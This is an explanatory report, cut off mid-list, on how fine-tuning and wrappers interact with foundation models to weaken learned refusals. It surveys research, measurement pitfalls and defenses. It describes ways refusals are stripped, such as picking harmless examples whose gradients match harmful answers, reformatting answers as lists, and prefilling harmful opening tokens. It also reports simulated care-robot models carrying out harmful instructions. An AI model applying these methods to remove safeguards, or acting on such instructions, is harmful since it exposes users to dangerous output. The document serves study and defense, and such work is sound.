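# Interacting failures between foundation models and downstream adaptations

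## What is an interacting failure, and which developer controls what?

A foundation model is a general AI model, trained on broad data, that others adapt to many uses. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are foundation models. So are Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, which anyone can download. Developing a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Few organisations can afford that, so most companies that want an AI product start from a model that somebody else has trained.

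The upstream developer trains and supplies the foundation model. The downstream developer is a second organisation that fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further on chosen examples) or builds a product around it. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains the language model, the app's developer fine-tunes it, and two unrelated hospitals supply the data.

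An interacting failure is one that neither the foundation model nor the adaptation explains alone. Adaptation here means any change the downstream developer makes, whether to the model's internals or to what surrounds it. Each developer can test its own part and find nothing wrong, and the finished app can still do harm.

### How a model learns, and learns to refuse

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer has the network predict each next fragment of an enormous amount of text. When a prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text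 and has no particular tendency to be careful. Given the opening of a poison recipe, it may well continue the recipe, because text on the internet sometimes does.

The upstream developer then trains the model further, in a stage called post-training. This includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. The model learns to refuse harmful requests at this stage. The developer includes such requests among the examples and shows or rewards answers that decline them, which changes the model's weights so that it tends to decline.

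Refusal is a learned behavior stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, with no separate set of rules to enforce it. It therefore works usually but not always, and later training can change it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives the example of a model whose upstream developer has trained it to refuse to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons. A downstream developer could potentially override that training. Many upstream developers also run filters, which are separate programs that block harmful requests or answers, but copying the model's weights does not automatically copy the filters.

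### Two ways of adapting a model

Fine-tuning trains the model further, using the same method as the original training but far fewer examples, such as a few thousand summaries of doctors' visits. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of memory, so many developers train a small add-on instead. The best-known method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a correction to them. Suppose one block of the model is a grid W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. LoRA replaces W with W + PQ, where P is a 4,096 by 8 grid and Q is an 8 by 4,096 grid. Training changes only P and Q, which together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. This small correction can still have a large effect, because the model uses W + PQ every time it computes with that block.

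The other way to adapt a model leaves its weights unchanged. The downstream developer builds a wrapper around the model, which can include standing instructions, documents that the system retrieves and adds to the model's input, tools the model can operate, and filters. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the Stanford report that gave these models their name, describes the simplest case, in which a written prompt steers the output of a model with frozen weights. Other wrappers add much more than a prompt. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. The doctors' app could also work this way, without any training, by using an instruction to summarise in plain language, the patient's record fetched from a database, and a tool that files the result.

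### Who can see and change what

How a downstream developer can adapt a model depends on its access to the model. Many models are available only through an application programming interface (API). The upstream developer controls the computers that run the model, and the downstream developer's software sends text to it and receives text back. Other models have public weights, which anyone can download and run. *Federated Foundation Language Model Post-Training Should Focus on Open-Source Models* (2025) classifies adaptation methods by access. Developers can use all of them with public weights, including full fine-tuning and LoRA. Through an API, they can use only prompting and whatever fine-tuning options the provider offers, if any.

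Even when an API offers fine-tuning, customers may not learn how the model was changed. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) noted that OpenAI did not disclose whether its service trained all the weights or only an add-on. OpenAI is now phasing out its fine-tuning service. According to *Supervised fine-tuning*, a page of OpenAI's documentation, new users can no longer access it, and existing fine-tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires their base models. From January 6, 2027, OpenAI will also restrict existing customers from creating new fine-tuning jobs. However, Tessl, a software vendor, wrote after the announcement that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude still offered managed fine-tuning through cloud services.

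The table below sets the two arrangements side by side. Real offers vary, and some fall in between.

| | API: upstream developer | API: downstream developer | Public weights: upstream developer | Public weights: downstream developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Holds them and can change them | Cannot see them; can alter a copy only through a fine-tuning service, if one exists | Can see its own; has no power over copies | Can inspect and change every number in its copy |
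| Fine-tuning method | Chooses it and may keep it private | Supplies the examples and picks among the options on offer | Has no say | Chooses any method it can afford |
| Original training data and refusal training | Knows both | Knows what the upstream developer publishes | Knows both | Knows what the upstream developer publishes; the weights do not reveal the rest |
| Wrapper | Can see text that crosses the API, as far as contracts allow, but not the product around it | Writes it and sees all of it | Sees nothing | Writes it and sees all of it |
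| Filters | Can run its own on every request and answer | Can add more; cannot switch off the upstream ones | Can supply some; cannot make anyone use them | Can add, replace or omit them |
| Updates and withdrawal | Can update or retire the model for everyone | Has to adjust to the upstream timetable | Can publish a new version; cannot recall the old one | Decides whether and when to update |

Each arrangement in the last row has a benefit and a drawback. With an API, the upstream developer can repair a fault for all customers at once, but the same repair can change the behaviour of a product that a customer has already tested. Retirement at least comes with notice, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires faster retirement. With public weights, the downstream developer has a model that doesn't change, but a known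 flaw can stay in use for years because nobody can make the holders of old copies replace them.

In both arrangements, the developer that knows how the refusals got into the model is not the one that sees the finished product.

### Inherited faults, downstream faults and interacting failures

An inherited fault is present in the foundation model before any adaptation. For example, the model in the doctors' app might already have confused two drugs with similar names when it was released, and the app now confuses them too. The upstream developer could have found this fault by testing the model alone.

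A purely downstream fault appears whichever foundation model is used. If some doses in the hospitals' records are in the wrong units, any model trained on those records will learn wrong doses, so the remedy is to correct the records.

Now suppose the foundation model reliably refuses to tell a distressed user how much of a medicine would be lethal. The hospitals' notes are accurate and contain nothing harmful, but after fine-tuning on them, the app answers the question. A different foundation model fine-tuned on the same notes still refuses. The failure comes from the combination of this model and these notes, because the model refused before fine-tuning and the same notes did not make the other model answer.

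The idea also appears in legal writing. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a risk may come from the interaction of technologies along a supply chain rather than from any one supplier's decision, and that such a risk may not appear until the product is in use.

### The same problem in reactors, spacecraft and telephones

Safety engineers encountered interacting failures long before language models existed. In 1979, more than half of the reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, traces the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators would have easily handled any one of them on its own, but together they produced accurate but misleading readings. The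 operators responded as they had been trained to, which made matters worse.

Perrow thought such accidents were inevitable in systems with both interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tight coupling, meaning that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. He considered them far less common, though, than accidents caused by the ordinary failure of a single component. When a new AI product malfunctions, it is therefore worth checking for a fault in one part before blaming the combination.

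Several components failed at Three Mile Island, but Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed that accidents can happen without any component failing. Her main example in *Engineering a Safer World* is the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The software was specified to treat such signals as a landing, so it shut down the engines. The lander crashed even though the legs and the software had both met their requirements.

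Leveson calls this a component interaction accident and distinguishes reliability from safety, which engineers often conflate. Reliability is the probability that a part does what its requirements specify. Safety is the absence of unacceptable losses, and only a whole system can have it. Making each part more reliable may therefore do nothing for safety. Leveson told MIT News that these accidents are becoming more common because engineers could exhaustively test the simpler machines of the past but cannot do this with software-heavy systems.

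Organisations can interact badly in the same way. The car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. Leveson writes that the people who dealt with the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable had each made reasonable decisions with the information they had, but did not know how their decisions affected everyone else's. Two AI developers in separate companies are in a fairly similar position.

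Interacting failures are still avoidable. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) criticize Perrow for considering only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which itself adds complexity. Designers can also remove hazards, simplify the system, or loosen the links between its parts. They attribute the safety of air traffic control to designers dividing the sky into sectors and keeping handovers between them few and controlled.

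Telephone software offers a more everyday example. A feature is an added function such as call forwarding. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, lists about a dozen ways in which features that work on their own go wrong in combination. In one case, Bob forwards his calls to Carol, who has turned on Do Not Disturb. When someone calls Bob, Carol's phone rings anyway, because the system does not apply Do Not Disturb to forwarded calls. In another, Carol blocks calls from Alice, but forwarding relabels Alice's call as Bob's and it gets through. This looks much like a safety measure defeated by an innocent addition. Griffeth, in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, examined eight common features and found 37 specified interactions across 20 of the 28 possible pairs. Not all of these are defects. Zave insists that many interactions are useful, so an interaction between two parts is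 not by itself evidence of a fault.

Machine learning makes the problem harder because models lack specifications, according to *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021). A tax program has a right answer for every input, so an engineer can check each module and find which one went wrong. Nobody can write down the right output of a language model for every input. The paper's example is a system that captions photographs, using one model to detect objects, another to compose sentences and a third to rank them. For a picture of a teddy bear, the detector wrongly reported a computer. When researchers corrected the detector's output by hand, the caption got worse, because it now mentioned a person holding the bear although the detected objects did not include a person.

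AI products differ from the older examples in two ways. The lander's parts met written requirements, whereas a foundation model that passes its tests has only done well on a sample of questions, which is a much weaker guarantee. Call forwarding also remains a separate piece of software after installation, as a wrapper does, but fine-tuning changes the model itself. Hopkins and colleagues compare the result to a blended soup rather than Lego bricks, which keep their shape. Developers can detach a LoRA add-on to recover the original model, but they cannot identify where in the combined model the add-on's behaviour ends and the original's begins.

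### Measuring an interaction

Without a specification to check against, an evaluator has to compare models. The usual measure is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils, which papers often call the attack success rate. *DataRx* (2026) uses the simplest comparison, subtracting the rate before fine-tuning from the rate after. A positive result means the model has become less safe. The subtraction removes inherited faults because they affect both rates, but it cannot distinguish a purely downstream fault from an interacting failure, since either would raise the rate after fine-tuning.

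A second foundation model makes that separation possible. Call the models A and B, give both the same adaptation, and let R stand for the rate of unsafe answers:

interaction = [R(B adapted) − R(B)] − [R(A adapted) − R(A)]

Statisticians use the same double difference to judge whether a treatment works differently in two groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both models start at 1%. After adaptation A rises to 2% and B to 20%. B has gained 19 percentage points and A has gained 1, so the interaction is 18 points. Two more invented cases show what the subtraction removes:

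| Invented case | A: before and after | B: before and after | Double difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited fault in B | 1%, 1% | 20%, 20% | 0 points |
| Purely downstream fault | 1%, 20% | 1%, 20% | 0 points |
| Interacting failure | 1%, 2% | 1%, 20% | 18 points |

The test takes fairly little work for a wrapper, since the developer can often put another model behind the same instructions and tools. Fine-tuning requires more work because the developer has to repeat the training on a second model.

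The result depends on which two models are compared. A difference of 18 points may mean that B is fragile or that A is unusually robust. If the evaluator had compared B with a third model that also went from 1% to 20%, the interaction would have been zero. The double difference is also zero when an adaptation weakens refusals equally in every foundation model. The case then looks purely downstream, although the harm depends on a weakness in how all those models learned to refuse. Using several comparison models is better than using one, but it does not reveal a weakness that all of them share.

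Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the scale. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A's rate rises from 1% to 2% and B's from 10% to 20%. The interaction is 9 percentage points, since B rose by 10 points and A by 1, but there is none on a ratio scale because both rates doubled. Someone counting harmed users will care about the percentage points, while someone looking for a difference in mechanism may prefer the ratio. The evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the results.

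The double difference also depends on how R is measured. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that conclusions about the effect of fine-tuning can change with the test questions and with the evaluator that grades the answers. Some fine-tuned models answered safety questions with incoherent text, which automatic graders did not grade reliably. If B answers in gibberish after adaptation and A does not, the double difference partly measures how the grader treats gibberish.

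It is also unclear what "the same adaptation" means for two different models. The same data and learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) may disrupt one model more than the other. Vishnubhotla and colleagues want experimenters to fine-tune towards a capability goal. Here that would mean training A and B until they summarise doctors' visits equally well, and only then comparing their safety. This seems the better definition of "same" for anyone choosing between two models for a product, though the two may get different amounts of training.

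The interaction is calculated from four measured rates, each with its own sampling error. If the evaluator sends 100 requests to each version of each model and treats the four samples as independent, the invented 18-point interaction has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If B had risen only to 7%, the interaction would be 5 points with a standard error of a little over 3, and chance could easily produce that. The true uncertainty is larger because these standard errors leave out variation between training runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprising variance in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. One training run per model is therefore not enough, even if the evaluator tests it with many requests.

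*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) comes close to running this comparison on real models. It applied several lightweight fine-tuning methods, including LoRA, to models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families and measured how each model's safety changed from its own starting point, which is the quantity inside each pair of brackets above. Gemma got worse in all 11 categories of safety question, Llama held up best, and Qwen's changes were mixed. This pattern is what interaction would look like, but only Gemma's average decline was statistically significant, and in the joint analysis of method and model, only one pairwise contrast was significant.

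## How much does fine-tuning change a model's safety?

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest chat version of Meta's Llama 2, both of which initially refused nearly every harmful request. They trained each model for one pass (an epoch) through Alpaca or Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They sent each model 330 harmful requests covering 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmful-compliance rate is the share of answers that got the worst grade.

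After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama 2's rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly raised the rates slightly less, to 23.9% and 12.1%. A third dataset, which teaches a language model to discuss pictures, raised Llama 2's rate from 0% to 18.8%. A deliberate attack using 100 openly harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate much further, to 91.8%. The developers who used Alpaca and Dolly intended no harm, and their models still worked well on ordinary tasks, so they had little reason to suspect a problem.

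After fine-tuning on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose by more percentage points than Llama 2's. Llama 2's rate rose by a larger factor, more than fiftyfold, but Llama 2 had given only one harmful answer out of 330 before fine-tuning, so percentage points are the better measure here.

Both models are now old, and the same fine-tuning does not always give the same result. In 2025, Fraser and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune a later model, GPT-4o-mini, on the same two instruction collections, and its harmful-compliance rate fell. They suspected that OpenAI had built safeguards into the service. The training log contained a reference to a safety evaluation, but customers could not see what OpenAI had done. The open models in the study had no such protection, and all of them complied with harmful requests more often after fine-tuning.

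### One hundred models, including medical and legal ones

Qi and colleagues trained their own models for the experiment. In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) also studied models that people use. Their 100 models include widely deployed medical and legal fine-tunes, and open foundation models that they compared before and after controlled adaptation.

The two groups complement each other. A hospital might install a published medical model, but the model's maker may have changed the data and the training method and added safety examples, all at once. A controlled adaptation makes it much easier to identify what caused a change in safety, though it may not resemble any real product.

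Khan and colleagues tested models on general and domain-specific safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Harmless fine-tuning produced large changes in measured safety, in both directions. Models frequently improved on one benchmark and got worse on another, so the same model could look safer or less safe depending on which benchmark its developer picked.

An average over benchmarks can hide a decline in one area if another improves. Suppose a medical model becomes better at refusing to write malware and worse at declining to recommend dangerous doses. Its average score might not change, but a hospital using it would care mostly about the doses. Khan and colleagues conclude that tests of the original model cannot replace tests of the fine-tuned one, and that developers should retest in the setting where they will use the model. They also warn about failures outside the target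 domain, which a medical benchmark would miss.

Two explanations for the contradictory results are both partly true. Safety may consist of several separate habits, and fine-tuning may strengthen some while weakening others. Some of the benchmarks may also measure safety poorly. Experiments that change one thing at a time help to tell these explanations apart.

### The same lessons in nine languages

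Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, varied the language of the training data but kept its content fixed. They generated 1,000 everyday instructions with answers, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into eight languages besides English. They used LoRA to fine-tune six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, repeating each run three times. With variations in the settings, this came to 357 models.

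Hawkins and colleagues tested safety with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics. They ran it in English and in the language of the training data, using translations that native speakers had corrected. The table shows how often the smallest model in each family complied with these requests before and after one epoch of fine-tuning.

| Model | Training language | Tested in English | Tested in the training language |
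|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | same test |
| | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | same test |
| | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | same test |
| | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
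| | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

Gemma got much worse everywhere, and Qwen's rates fell everywhere. Llama trained on Hindi became less safe on the English version of the test and safer on the Hindi version.

The most troubling result came from a larger Gemma model with 4 billion weights. Fine-tuning it on English data hardly changed how often it fulfilled harmful requests on the English test, and fine-tuning on other languages generally lowered that rate. But after fine-tuning on Portuguese data, the model fulfilled four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. A developer of a Portuguese product who ran only the standard English benchmark would have missed this increase.

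The original models usually complied with harmful requests less often in other languages than in English, possibly because they were worse at those languages. Some of the fourfold increase after Portuguese training could therefore come from the model's better Portuguese rather than a weaker tendency to refuse. Harmful answers are just as bad for Portuguese users under either explanation.

Competence did not consistently predict safety. As the smallest Gemma and Llama models became more compliant with harmful requests, Gemma's scores on a short test of general knowledge rose, while Llama's fell. A developer therefore cannot infer that a model still refuses harmful requests because it performs its intended task well.

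These models are small enough to run on a phone. Hawkins and colleagues also tested three larger models, with 8 to 14 billion weights, using gentler training and only English and Hindi data. On the English test, Llama's compliance rose and Qwen's fell, as with the smaller versions.

### Medical models in charge of a robot

Other evidence comes from finished medical models. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, put 72 language models in charge of a simulated robot in a hospital room. Each model received a description of the room, a list of 11 things the robot could do, and one of 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring a sounding emergency alarm. GPT-5.4 judged whether the model's reply and planned actions violated the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

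Fourteen of the models were medical fine-tunes, which Nakao and Takemoto compared with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven had a lower violation rate than their counterpart. The average rate was 3.4 percentage points lower after medical fine-tuning, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.451).

The results behind that average differ in a fairly clear pattern by product. The UltraMedical models, built on Llama 3 and 3.1, consistently had lower violation rates than the originals. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models had higher ones, though most of these also started from Llama 3 or 3.1. The foundation model alone evidently does not determine whether fine-tuning raises or lowers the violation rate. Google's MedGemma was worse than its counterpart at 4 billion weights and better at 27 billion, although the two versions may not have had identical training.

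The even split may slightly understate the harm from fine-tuning. Models in the Llama family carried out 80.7% of harmful instructions on average, so their violation rates had little room to rise. Fine-tuning might raise or lower the rate somewhat, but the bigger problem for anyone building a care robot on such a model is that the original was already unfit for the job.

### How far can the measurements be trusted?

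Some of the most dramatic published changes in safety are measurement errors. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models on tasks with checkable answers, then asked them 1,840 harmful questions from four sources. Llama Guard 3, a Meta model trained to detect unsafe content, graded the replies. The table shows the percentage it graded as harmful for the version of each model that did best at its new task.

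| Fine-tuning task | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| School mathematics | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science with written reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Science, one-letter answers | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| Reading, yes-or-no answers | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

The two Qwen models seemed to become dangerous after learning to answer multiple-choice science questions because they had lost the ability to hold a conversation. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the replies, they found that models trained this way answered nearly everything with a single letter, including the harmful questions. Llama Guard graded many of these replies as unsafe, even though a reply of "C" is useless to somebody who wants to build a weapon.

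Incoherence can also make a model look safer than it is, because a model that can't answer anything properly will score well on a test that counts harmful answers. After fine-tuning, the smallest Qwen model in the nine-language study complied less with harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that it was breaking down. Some of its apparent improvement in safety is probably due to incoherence.

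Excluding the one-letter and yes-or-no tasks, most changes in the table are under 2 percentage points. The exception is Qwen3 4B, which improved by 13 to 19 points. These changes are much milder than those from 2023, but the tasks, the grader and the length of training all differ, so the comparison does not show that newer models are more robust.

Graders also measure different things. Llama Guard detects harmful content, while the grader supplied with SORRY-Bench checks whether the model did what the user asked. Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both to models trained on Alpaca, where garbled answers were less of a problem. The share of fulfilled requests was generally higher than the share of harmful answers, since a model can answer a dangerous question safely without refusing. For the smallest Llama model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training.

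One of Fraser and colleagues' examples shows how much the measures can differ. A user asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law at Easter dinner. A fine-tuned Llama model replied with a vague remark about the economy, while a fine-tuned Mistral model produced a list of abusive remarks. The SORRY-Bench grader counted both replies as fulfilling the request.

Even with the same grader, the choice of questions can reverse the conclusion. After training on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B had a harmfulness rate well below the original model's on SORRY-Bench but above it on BeaverTails-Intent, another of the four question sets. Khan and colleagues found contradictions of this kind across many models. The two sets contain different requests, and fine-tuning probably affected refusals of some more than others. Qi and colleagues had already observed this pattern in their own experiments, where requests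 about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the most affected.

Chance also affects safety after fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues trained a small Llama model on Dolly five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines chance details of training such as the order of the examples. After four epochs, one run had a harmful-compliance rate of 73% and another had 82%. Part of that gap came from the test itself, because the models generated text with some randomness, as chatbots normally do. When prompted twice for a racist insult, the same model produced a reprimand once and complied once. Results from repeated tests of a single model also varied more after fine-tuning than before.

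A gap of 9 points can make a useless safety precaution look effective, but it did not change the direction of the main result. Both open models that Fraser and colleagues tested became substantially less safe on both datasets with every seed.

Results differ on whether longer fine-tuning makes a model less safe. Fraser and colleagues found that compliance with harmful requests rose or stayed high over five epochs. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness generally rose in the first epoch or two and then fell, for reasons they could not explain. Hawkins and colleagues found little difference on the English test between one epoch and three, but by five epochs compliance often dropped to zero, apparently because the models had stopped working.

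### Size and direction

In experiments, fine-tuning an open model on harmless data usually weakens its refusals. In *SafeTune* (2026), for example, 15 of 16 fine-tuned models refused less than the originals. Fine-tuning also affects behaviour other than refusals. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) reports that it worsened behaviour on an unrelated test in three settings and improved it in one. Results for finished medical products are more mixed, and in the robot study about as many improved as deteriorated.

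Many of the exceptions, where fine-tuning improved safety, are Qwen models. Several of these began with high rates of harmful compliance, so they had more room to fall. The starting rate does not reliably predict the direction of change, however, since the smallest Gemma model began at 30% and its rate more than doubled. A developer with a particular model and dataset cannot yet tell in advance whether fine-tuning will raise or lower harmful compliance.

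Credible changes in safety range from under 2 percentage points to more than 40. Much of that range comes from the combination of model and data, which the double difference measures. The nine-language study allows this calculation for two models that started close together, Gemma 3 1B at 30.2% and Llama 3.2 1B at 34.5%. With English training data, Gemma gained 35.3 points on the English test and Llama gained 3.9, so the interaction is 31 points. It is 27 points with Portuguese data and 31 with Hindi data. Even counting only a single run of the 440 questions, the standard error is about 4.5 points, so these results are not sampling noise.

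Hawkins and colleagues repeated the experiment, changing only the fixed factor by which LoRA multiplies its correction to the weights, which they reduced from 8 to 2. Both models still became less safe in all three languages, but the interaction shrank to 13 points with English data and 6 with Hindi. It disappeared with Portuguese data, which made Llama less safe by 7.6 points and Gemma by 6.6, even though Gemma had been much more fragile than Llama at the higher factor.

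## Why can harmless training data weaken a model's refusals?

The difference between Gemma and Llama shrank when Hawkins and colleagues trained both more gently, so an explanation has to account for how aggressively a model is trained, as well as for the model and the data. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and most start from what happens in a single training step.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a training example, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is a number that is high when the correct token got a low probability. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount scaled by the learning rate. Nothing in this procedure protects refusals.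 If the training data are summaries of doctors' visits, the loss measures only how well the model predicts those summaries, so making refusals less likely does not raise it.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues gave Llama 2 330 harmful requests. The chat version began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. The base model, which has had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. When they started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2%, because the base model had already learned from ordinary text how such a sentence continues. When they instead started the chat version's answers with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content 42% of the time.

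Refusal training can succeed by changing little more than the opening of a response, because the probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. If training makes the first token very unlikely, the whole answer becomes very unlikely, even if the model is still almost certain to continue it once that token appears. Qi, Panda and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. One cause is the training data, since people who write example refusals don't begin with part of a harmful answer and then stop. The mathematics of training may also contribute. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives conditions under which refusal training changes mainly the early tokens and leaves later predictions close to the base model's.

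Harmless data can also disrupt the opening words of a model's refusals. Chat models assign very high probability to cheerful openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while a downstream developer's examples usually start directly with the answer. This mismatch makes the loss on the first tokens high, which produces large gradients and large weight changes in the first training steps. Qi, Panda and colleagues suggest that these changes disrupt the refusal openings as well. Consistent with this explanation, most of the harm in their experiment appeared early. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 on SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries, its harmful-compliance rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first 10 steps and was 25.5% after more than 600.

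They then penalised changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens. With this penalty, SAMSum raised the rate to 3.2%, compared with 23.4% in ordinary training. The penalised training also used a warm-up, in which the learning rate rose gradually over the first 10 steps. In control experiments reported in the appendix, warm-up without the penalty gave 3.8%, and the penalty without warm-up gave 23.1%. On a dataset of database queries, either measure alone was enough to keep the rate low. The penalty did help against deliberate attacks with harmful examples, where warm-up alone had no effect. For harmless data, these results point more clearly to large early training steps as the cause than to changes in the first five tokens.

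Gemma's rate rose only from 1.8% to 2.0% on SAMSum. This change differs from Llama 2's by about 22 percentage points, but the difference can't be attributed to an interaction alone because Gemma's learning rate was a quarter of Llama's. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the harm reported in the literature to such settings. In its experiments, more careful choices of learning rate, number of examples per step and number of steps cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5%.

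Refusals may also depend on a small fraction of a model's weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment from *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) in which removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while removing a random 3% had a negligible effect.

An upstream developer can make refusals deeper, so that the model can still refuse after an answer has begun harmfully. Qi, Panda and colleagues further trained Llama 2 on 256 harmful requests, with answers that often began harmfully and then switched to a refusal. Fine-tuning the model on SAMSum without warm-up then raised its harmful-compliance rate to only 2.1%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also deepened refusals by changing the order of the safety training, which suppressed unsafe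 tokens 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100 of an answer.

### Harmless examples that push the wrong way

Some harmless examples do far more damage than others. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for them by comparing gradients. Suppose the model takes one training step on a harmless example. To a first approximation, its loss on a harmful example falls by

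η × (gradient on the harmless example · gradient on the harmful example)

where η is the learning rate and the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, the step that teaches the harmless answer also makes the harmful answer more likely. Researchers call this gradient conflict, because the update works against the refusal training.

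He et al. took 10 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a safe one. They scored every Alpaca example by how closely its gradient matched the average gradient of the harmful answers, minus how closely it matched that of the safe answers. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 0% of test requests before fine-tuning and 67% after fine-tuning on the 100 highest-scoring examples. Fine-tuning on 100 randomly chosen examples gave a rate of 13%. The selected examples were harmless, but they did as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones, which gave a rate of 66%.

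Many of the selected examples were lists or arithmetic. To test the role of format, He and colleagues rewrote the answers in the random 100 examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. The rate rose from 13% to 56%. They mention shallow alignment as a possible explanation, since a model that has learned to open with "1." no longer opens with "I'm sorry".

The damage also carried over between models. Examples selected with Llama 2 raised Gemma 7B's rate to 49%, compared with 34% for random examples. The gap was much smaller than on Llama 2, so the risk seems to depend partly on the data itself and partly on which model is trained on it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* extends the idea beyond the first step. It reports that harmless fine-tuning cumulatively moves the weights in dangerous directions, and it scores individual examples on that basis.

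### A path that bends

Geometry suggests that gradient conflict should be rare. In a space with billions of dimensions, one for each weight, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly at right angles. If refusals depended on 10 directions out of a billion, a random step would have on average only a hundred-millionth of its squared length in those directions. Most harmless fine-tuning should then have little effect on refusals.

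Springer and colleagues argue that this reassurance holds only for the first step. The gradient gives the slope of the loss at one point, and curvature is the way the slope changes as the weights move. A hiker who always walks straight downhill may set off due south and still end up in the west, because the valley bends. Their account has three conditions:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** Damage to refusals is concentrated in a few directions, and in these a small movement changes the model's behaviour a lot.
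2. **Initial orthogonality.** The first gradient of the new task is almost at right angles to those directions, so training looks safe.
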